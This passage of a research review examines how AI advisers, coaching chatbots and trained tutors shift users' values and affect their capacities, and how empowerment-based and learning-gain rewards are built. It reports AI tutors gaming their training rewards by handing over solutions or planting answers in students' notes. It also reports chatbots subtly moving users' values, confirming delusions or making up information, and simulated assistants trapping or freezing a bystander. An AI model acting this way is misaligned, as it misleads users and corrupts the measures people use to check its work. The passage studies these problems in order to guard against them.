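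Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people chatted for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each. All three models had the same instructions, which named no values, to be a "thinking partner" that helped the person reason without recommending an action, advocating values or settling the dilemma. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the post.

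The questionnaire covers four groups of values: openness to change (O), such as independence; self-enhancement (E), such as achievement and power; conservation (C), such as security and tradition; and self-transcendence (T), or concern for others. Rahman and colleagues combined them into one score:

personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (5C + 5T) / 10

The weight for each group is the number of questions about it. Before applying the formula, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their individual ratings, so that people with the same priorities get the same score even if one rates everything higher. A score of zero means equal priority for personal and social concerns. All four groups started slightly on the social side.

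After the second dilemma, the people who had chatted moved towards personal concerns by more than those who had read the summary:

| Model | Extra shift, in scale points | Effect size (*d*) | 
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| **Claude** | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| **Gemini** | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift was a rise in self-enhancement, meaning that people gave more weight to getting ahead. Their raw ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

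By the third dilemma, the chat groups' differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant. About two-thirds of this convergence came from the chat groups moving back, and the rest came from the reading group shifting towards personal concerns.

Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not significantly predict how far their values had moved. The advice participants gave reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but it didn't become more alike across the group, so a reader comparing the advice would have found no obvious sign of a common influence.

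This is a problem for the idea of a neutral thinking partner, because an adviser that withholds its verdict still has to decide what to mention, in what order and for how long. Giving each side equal space wouldn't solve this, since for some people one side deserves more. The fading of the effect is only partly reassuring, because the pharmacist could write her resignation letter at the end of the chat, before her usual priorities return the next morning. Her decision would probably also pass a test of endorsement that evening, because she would be judging it by the priorities the chat had just brought forward.

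There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Chatting took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading, so the extra thinking may have caused the shift, and a conversation with a human might have had the same effect. The researchers did not score which action people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift changed any advice. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers. A shift towards personal concerns may sometimes be an improvement, for instance for a young man who has never considered that he is allowed to leave home.

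Rahman and colleagues suspect that all three models pushed the same way because their training gives them a Western emphasis on achievement and independence, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The results give designers of AI coaches a reason to ask users about their priorities before the conversation and again a day later, because a list of values collected at the end of a session may partly reflect the session's influence.

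### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Chatbots meant to change people's minds can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while chats on unrelated subjects changed nothing. People found the two kinds of bot about equally likeable and convincing. But the persuasive bot changed people's verdicts on particular cases, while the thinking partners changed how much weight people gave to broad values, so the difference in duration may partly reflect what each study measured.

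Deliberate persuasion can also provoke resistance. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three bots built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them neutrally, one to favour cuts and one to favour increases. Compared with people who talked to the neutral bot, those who talked to the other two moved, on average, in the direction their bot favoured. But over half of the liberals who talked to the bot favouring increases reinforced their original positions, as did a third of the conservatives who talked to the bot favouring cuts. These proportions are less certain because another 178 people dropped out or didn't finish the required steps.

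The liberals could see which view the bot was promoting and resist it. A thinking partner that favours no conclusion gives its user no view to argue against, so its influence may be harder to resist, even if it is weaker and doesn't last as long.

### 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what effects a conversation can have, but not how often those effects occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause these distortions. They also rated four *amplifying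 factors*, circumstances that might make the distortions more likely.

| | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Distorted value judgements** | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI. | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Distorted actions** | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. | 1 in 6,000 |
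| **Vulnerability** (amplifying) | The user is in an acute crisis. | 1 in 300 |
| **Attachment** (amplifying) | The user's sense of self is bound up with the AI. | 1 in 1,200 |
| **Reliance** (amplifying) | The user can't get through the day without the AI. | 1 in 2,500 |
| **Authority** (amplifying) | The user submits completely to the AI's judgement. | 1 in 3,900 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Mild potential for each distortion was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The risk was concentrated where people go for coaching. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% in software development. Potential generally rose with each amplifying factor.

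In most of the worrying conversations, users asked to be told whether they were in the wrong, what to do or what to write, and they rarely objected to the answers. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People who had acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them. This helps explain why such conversations drew unusually many thumbs-up ratings, except where people's values or actions had been distorted.

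By this definition, disempowerment is separate from loss of capacity. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is deskilled without being disempowered. The pharmacist could also be disempowered without losing any skill, if she sent a letter that misrepresents her while still being able to write a better one. So a low rate of disempowerment can coexist with a good deal of lost skill.

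The rates are also rough. A Claude model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings were reported to be within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw conversations one at a time, so they would have missed a user who asks one harmless question every day until she no longer decides anything herself. They would also have misjudged someone who had thought for months before asking for a script.

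### Users who feel more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, based on video diaries and two-hour interviews in their homes and offices. Google funded the research and employs several of the researchers. The most common experience was a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers sorted into five kinds: getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people, and navigating institutions.

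That feeling persisted after serious failures. A chatbot promised Rhonda, a business owner, an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult and with raising her from 60% to over 80% of her potential.

Several users also worried about what they were losing. Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was getting dumb. Lila, who had long doubted herself, kept revising emails with ChatGPT because she assumed whatever it wrote was better than her own writing.

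People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called the chatbot her adviser and "big sister", said that her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. In Sharma's data, vulnerability and attachment were associated with a higher risk of disempowerment. People in Angela's position may have the most to gain from an adviser and also the most to lose from a bad one, and we can't tell from her own account which happened.

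Self-reports are good evidence of why people keep using a system that makes mistakes, and they include events that no transcript contains. Some of the claims can also be checked, such as whether Liam's door is fixed. Charmaine said her colleagues had noticed that she spoke differently. Since people usually speak at work without a chatbot, that is closer to an unassisted test than her own impression would be.

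Users' own reports are poor evidence of better judgement. Rahman's participants gave ratings that did not reflect how far their values had moved, and Cheng's participants preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the reported gains may be illusory, or may reflect confidence without new skills. Their sample also excluded people who had tried AI and stopped using it.

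The Stanford-led trial of abstaining from AI makes the gains harder to interpret, because participants reported feeling more competent and autonomous after time away from it. These are also self-reports, but the trial had a comparison group. Both findings could be true if AI helps people feel capable of more while they use it and a break reminds them what they can do alone. To find out whether either group decides better, researchers could give people an AI coach for some months, take it away, and follow them through a new decision. They could record what people found out beforehand, whom they talked to, and whether they still stood by their reasons a year later.

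## Training AI systems to build capacity

Developers could find out what an AI coach's users can do without it by taking it away after some months, but only once they had trained and released it. Some researchers are trying to move this test into training, so that a system is rewarded for making a person more capable. They need a measure of capacity that a computer can calculate thousands of times and that the system can't raise just by doing the person's work.

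### Empowerment

In machine learning, *empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated actions as a signal sent down a line and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the *channel capacity* from actions to later states, meaning the most information the actions could carry:

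empowerment = max I(a; s′)

Here, a is the person's action and s′ is the state some steps later. I is the mutual information, measured in bits, which is how much one learns about the later state from knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose among her actions. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. A driver who can take any of four exits from a roundabout has 2 bits of empowerment. If her steering wheel has come loose and turning it has no effect, she has 0 bits.

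A system can maximise this number without knowing what the person wants, and making her easier to please doesn't raise it. The assistant that soothed Alice out of her diet made her more satisfied, but it didn't enable her to bring about anything new.

Channel capacity is hard to calculate outside very small worlds, because it requires a search over everything the person might do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with *effective empowerment*, which takes the person's behaviour as it is. Their method records what a person and an assistant do and what state the world is in later. Neural networks learn to tell the states that really followed from states taken from other recordings, which gives estimates of two probabilities. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

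reward = log₂ [P(later state | situation, her action) / P(later state | situation)]

If knowing her action raises the probability of what happened from 0.2 to 0.8, the assistant's reward is 2 bits. If knowing her action doesn't change the probability, the reward is zero.

Myers and colleagues tested this early method only on simulated people. In the cooking game Overcooked, a model that imitated human players did the cooking while the assistant carried ingredients and dishes. In a cramped kitchen the pair averaged 91 points, against 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 with an older method based on empowerment. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot, then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

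Using the person's actual behaviour makes the calculation possible, but it changes what the number measures. Someone who always takes the same one of four exits has an effective empowerment of zero, because seeing her take it again provides no new information, even though she could still take the other three. An assistant could therefore raise her score by making her more restless, which would change her preferences and not her capacities.

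Myers and colleagues also proved that effective empowerment puts a lower bound on how well people do at their own goals on average. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world, which real goals are not. They warn that maximising empowerment can work against what a person wants. In their example, a family that has a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that kept the family's options open would discourage them from having a child.

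### An assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often accept a long block of suggested code and then have to find the part where the assistant guessed wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable part and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real choice.

The training began with 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution attempted by another AI model standing in for a human programmer. The method picks a random point in a solution and uses a language model to estimate how likely the next stretch of text is. The assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, which was about 80% in the simulations.

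Predictability is linked to empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than the action itself contains. If anyone can guess the next line of code, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. But some choices that are hard to guess, such as a variable's name, may make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant will sometimes stop at choices that don't matter.

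With a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained in a more ordinary way. Ellis and colleagues then ran a study in which 18 people each tried two assistants for 15 minutes without knowing which was which. One was the empowering assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Most participants (78%) said they would prefer to use the empowering assistant. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

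These results are good if the goal is an assistant that people find less annoying, but they don't show that anyone became a better programmer. Participants worked alone for 25 minutes at the start but weren't given a problem to solve without the assistant at the end. Predictable code may also be what a beginner most needs to practise.

### When the assistant is gone

An assistant can raise a user's empowerment and still make her less capable. Suppose she can reliably reach 4 outcomes alone, which is 2 bits of empowerment. With an assistant she can reach 16, or 4 bits. After a year in which the assistant has done most of the work, she can reach only 2 outcomes without it, or 1 bit. She might lose the other 2 through lack of practice, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation.

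The measure rises from 2 bits to 4 when the assistant is present, but falls from 2 to 1 without it. If the assistant's reward counts only the time when it is present, it earns 4 bits throughout, and the reward gives it no incentive to prevent the loss. To reward lasting capacity, a developer would have to measure the change without the assistant, either by regularly removing it or by predicting what would happen if it were removed.

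### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can also take options away from people it isn't serving. For instance, a manager's scheduling assistant may keep booking the best meeting rooms until nobody else can find one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated worlds of 25 squares where a user and a bystander each walked to their own goals and boxes could block their way. The assistants served only the user. Some learned to maximise her empowerment, and others learned to infer her goal and help her reach it.

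Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each level of ability and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push nearby boxes** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push and pull nearby boxes** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
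| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stopped on the bystander's goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. The second case counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the percentages depend partly on that baseline. The baseline is less likely to explain the difference between the columns in the last row. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because its movements interfered with the user's route. The empowering assistant calculated the user's options assuming that the bystander would wander, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

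Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, and did not change it significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer of her goals, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no correct answer about how much weight to give each person.

### A proposal for a fair objective

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to settle such trade-offs with explicit principles. They first replace channel capacity with a measure of the goals a person could reach if she had them:

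power = log₂ Σ C²

C is her chance of reaching a goal, reduced if reaching it takes a long time, and the sum runs over all the goals she might have. If she can choose among four goals and reach any of them for certain, her power is 2 bits, as before. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Reliable options therefore count for much more than unlikely ones. The measure also allows for human mistakes, so a system that maximised it would not give people more options than they could handle.

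To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula in which losses to the weakest weigh most:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a group power of −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If an assistant raises one of them to 4 bits and the other drops to 1, their total rises from 4 to 5 bits, but the group's power falls to −log₂(1/16 + ½) ≈ 0.83. An assistant with this objective would avoid the change, whereas one that maximized the total would make it.

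Heitzig and Potham also suggest that designers could discourage dependence by making the system plan as if it had a small chance of failing, so that people's ability to cope without it would matter. How small the chance can be depends on the formula. Suppose a system can either do a woman's work, giving her 4 bits while it runs and 1 bit if it fails, or teach her, giving her 3 bits either way. If it averages bits, it will prefer teaching only if it assumes a chance of failure above one in three. A one-step version of Heitzig and Potham's formula, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, lowers that threshold to one in seven. Doubling ξ lowers it to one in 21. A system that assumed failure one time in a hundred would still do her work in all three cases.

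Heitzig and Potham's proposal is still theoretical and has not been tested in experiments. It also has a weakness that matters for any account of influence. The formula measures what people can achieve but doesn't measure how the system helps them achieve it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They suggest adding a penalty for misleading people, since the formula doesn't include one.

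### The assistance dilemma

A tutor has a more definite aim than a general assistant, because someone has already decided what the student should learn. But the tutor still has to decide how much help to give, a problem Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the *assistance dilemma* in 2007. A student who gets too little help stays stuck, while too much help means the tutor does the work the student would have learned from.

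Language models usually err by helping too much. They learn from text in which answers follow questions, and later from ratings of single replies. A question that will benefit the student five turns later tends to look less helpful than an answer. Researchers have therefore tried to train tutors by trial and error on whole conversations, with a second AI model playing the student.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, did this with a method known as TutorRL. After each conversation about a maths problem, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and AI judges checked whether the tutor had taught well. The reward was:

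reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0)

The flaw is that the student attempts the same problem with the whole conversation in view, so the student can copy the answer if the tutor has stated it. Suppose telling gets the student to 95% correct and careful questions get the student to 60%. Without a penalty, telling scores higher. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, telling still scores 0.75, compared with 0.60 for questioning. Questioning scores higher only when λ is above 0.35, and that threshold differs from problem to problem.

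In the experiments, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 percentage points with λ = 0, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations. With λ = 1.5, the tutor gave it away in only 5.4%, and the gain fell to 21.2 points. Much of the larger gain probably came from copying, so the smaller one is not evidence of worse teaching.

Another approach rewards the tutor for teaching in ways experts approve of. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score whole conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer, adapting to the student and emotional support. Its simulated student was more elaborate, tracking which pieces of knowledge the student had mastered, along with traits such as perseverance and attention. Training raised the tutor's score for withholding answers from 41.1 to 76.5, and its score for getting students to think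 about their own thinking from 37.0 to 82.6.

PEARL's reward depends on what the tutor does, not on what the student can do afterwards. This is reasonable if the eight qualities help people learn, as much educational research suggests. But a tutor can learn to sound like a good teacher without helping the student learn. A human inspector who watches lessons but never tests the students has the same problem.

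### A test without the tutor's words

In October 2026, Jakub Macina, who had worked on TutorRL, and two colleagues published a method that rewards a version of the unassisted test. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, call it EDUARDO. It works in four steps:

1. The simulated student attempts a test problem 16 times, before any tutoring, to establish how often it succeeds.
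2. The tutor helps it with a different problem that has the same structure. For example, the lesson may be about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test about 34,034.
3. The method replaces everything the tutor said with the word "hidden" and leaves only what the student wrote.
4. The student attempts the test problem another 16 times, with only those notes to look at.

The student can no longer copy the tutor's answer, and the answer would be wrong for the new problem anyway. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

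gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 improves from 0.25 to 0.625. That is an improvement of 0.375 out of a possible 0.75, so the gain is 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 is also a gain of 0.5, so the tutor has as much reason to help with hard problems as with easy ones. If the student gets worse, the score is the raw drop in accuracy.

The tutor receives this gain only if everything it says is correct and it does not hand over the solution. Otherwise the conversation scores −0.2, however much the student learned. Naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as handing over the solution, even if the tutor phrases it as a question. Very long replies also reduce the reward.

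The second gate was still necessary with the new test. Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor with and without the gates, and the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.25 with them and 0.23 without. But the tutor trained without gates gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for the tutor trained with them. Giving away the solution no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce it either, so training didn't discourage the habit. Some tutors also got around the test during development, for example by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's notes.

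The comparison used one model size and one training run per version, so the exact percentages could change. It is still a useful warning that a learning score alone may not distinguish a tutor that teaches from one that gives students the answers.

The reward did not list good teaching techniques, yet the largest tutor changed how it taught. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. On recorded lessons, a separate scoring model rated the tutor's replies above the human teacher's 89% of the time. On a second set of lessons, however, the tutor did slightly worse than it had before training.

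Instructions can also produce such behaviour without special training. On another benchmark, Macina and colleagues included the criteria for good tutoring in commercial models' instructions. Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing students to reason rigorously rose from 0.48 to 0.92, well above the trained tutor's 0.67. A school that can write good instructions may not need a trained tutor, but a student using an ordinary chatbot at home probably won't write them.

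### What training removed

The trained tutor stopped asking the student to work independently entirely. Such requests are usually the start of *fading*, the gradual withdrawal of help that lets a learner take over. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of fading appear over several problems, while each training conversation covers only one. Sending the student off alone used up time and brought no benefit before the test.

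The omission is serious for a system meant to build capacity, because a student who answers good questions every evening may still depend on someone else to ask them. A longer training episode could fix the incentive by having the tutor help with five problems but rewarding it only for the sixth, which the student would do alone. Training would cost more, and it would be harder to tell which of the tutor's actions had helped.

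The student in all these experiments is also a machine. EDUARDO's is a frozen copy of a small language model from 2024, meaning that its internal settings never change, so it doesn't learn the way a person does. It does better on the test because its notes contain useful reasoning. If the students were human, a tutor whose student understood everything but wrote nothing down would get no credit on the masked test, while a tutor whose student wrote down a correct argument without following it would get full marks.

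The simulated student never gets bored or discouraged either, and it can't close the app, so encouraging it had no effect on the score. Training left encouragement at about 2% of the tutor's moves.

Even within the simulation, the gain is a poor way to tell tutors apart. Competent tutors all scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain evidently comes from the student's own attempts. Macina and colleagues did not test EDUARDO on people, and the mixed results of trials with human students are a good reason to do so.

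### Learning to race and park

People trained with one method have done well when tested without assistance, though on a physical skill. Some cars and aircraft use shared control, which blends the operator's steering with a computer's. This prevents accidents, but the operator may not realise how much she contributed to a good turn. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a form of shared control that steers learners towards situations they can learn from.

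The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. Srivastava and colleagues estimate how much can be learned from a situation by comparing two averages:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

On an easy straight, a novice does well with or without help, so the difference between the two is small. It is also small where she would crash even with help. It is largest where she can manage only with help, such as on a tight bend. The system plans a few moves ahead and chooses a path that balances learnability against speed and safety.

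It also helps less where there is more to learn. If the computer normally has 80% of the control and a bend's learnability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.75, the computer's share drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 20%, so the learner can feel what her own steering does. This resembles fading, but the help varies from place to place instead of shrinking as she improves. The full method updates its estimates as the learner gets better, but the hour-long human study used fixed estimates based on earlier novices.

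Sixty people took part, half on a simulated racetrack and half in a parallel-parking task. Each person drove alone, practised with either nudging, ordinary blended control or no help, and then drove alone again.

On the track, people who had practised with nudging improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had used blended control. The nudging group also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. In the parking task, their improvement reached more than seven times that of the blended-control group, but mainly when the car started at an angle nobody had practised. This result is encouraging because an unfamiliar start tests whether people learned to park or just memorised a manoeuvre.

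The ratios sound more impressive than they are, because people who used blended control improved very little and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. Each group had only ten people. The final test came straight after practice, so the study can't show what they would remember a week later.

Drivers who practised alone also cut their lap times by more than the nudged drivers did, while the nudged drivers became smoother and drove more like an expert. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving. But everyone had been told to finish as fast as possible. Whether nudging taught them better depends on whether they needed to learn speed or those other parts of good driving.

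### Choosing which capacities matter

A tutor or coach that builds a person's skill will usually also change what that person wants. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue for *Constructive Alignment*, in which designers govern how a system affects people's preferences over time instead of just satisfying their current ones. Like Carroll and colleagues, they use a model in which a system's actions can change the person who judges those actions. They want such changes to be coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty.

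Suppose a boy who disliked maths comes to enjoy it after a year with an AI tutor. One can apply the five criteria to him roughly as follows:

- **Coherent:** his new interest fits with the other things he cares about.
- **Reflectively endorsed:** he is glad of it when he thinks it over.
- **Epistemically grounded:** it rests on real progress, and not on a tutor that praised every answer.
- **Bounded against manipulation:** the tutor didn't keep him working through guilt or the fear of losing a streak.
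- **Empowering under uncertainty:** he can use what he learned even if he ends up wanting something quite different.

Together, the criteria cover more than any of the training objectives. A tutor could achieve a high learning gain by frightening the boy, and only the fourth criterion clearly rules that out. One criterion can also rule out cases that another allows. Beth, whose manipulators gave her a workaholic's values overnight, would have coherent preferences and endorse them, but the way she acquired them would fail the criterion on manipulation.

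The criteria can also conflict. A woman who decides to have a child may endorse her choice completely and still have fewer options afterwards. Kanwal and Tran's list would need some way to rank endorsement against options, and a designer who put options first would be pressing a particular view of a good life on her. Endorsement is hard to measure, too. Kanwal and Tran stress that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, so a system that kept checking for endorsement would influence the answer.

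All of the objectives require a choice about which capacities matter, though the choice is less obvious in some. Even empowerment, which looks neutral because it counts outcomes without ranking them, requires somebody to decide what counts as a different outcome. If a programmer's outcomes are the texts she could produce, choosing between two names for a variable counts as much as choosing between two designs. Heitzig and Potham's measure also depends on the list of possible goals. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate list could mislead the system, and they leave several parameters for people to set, including how strongly to protect the weakest.

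With tutors, the choice of which skills to build is easy to see. EDUARDO rewards solving a similar maths problem, so it builds that skill and neglects working alone, which the test doesn't cover. A designer can correct such a gap once someone notices it, and people can argue about a test more easily than about a formula for counting outcomes.

An adult can often choose for herself which capacities to build. A trainee engineer could tell an assistant that she wants to be able to find errors in her own code, and its developers could reward it for how well people like her find errors without help. A twelve-year-old can't choose in the same way, because she doesn't yet know what algebra or a second language would let her do. Adults will have to choose some of her capacities for her, and they owe her the same kind of justification for the reward used to train an AI tutor as for a school's curriculum.
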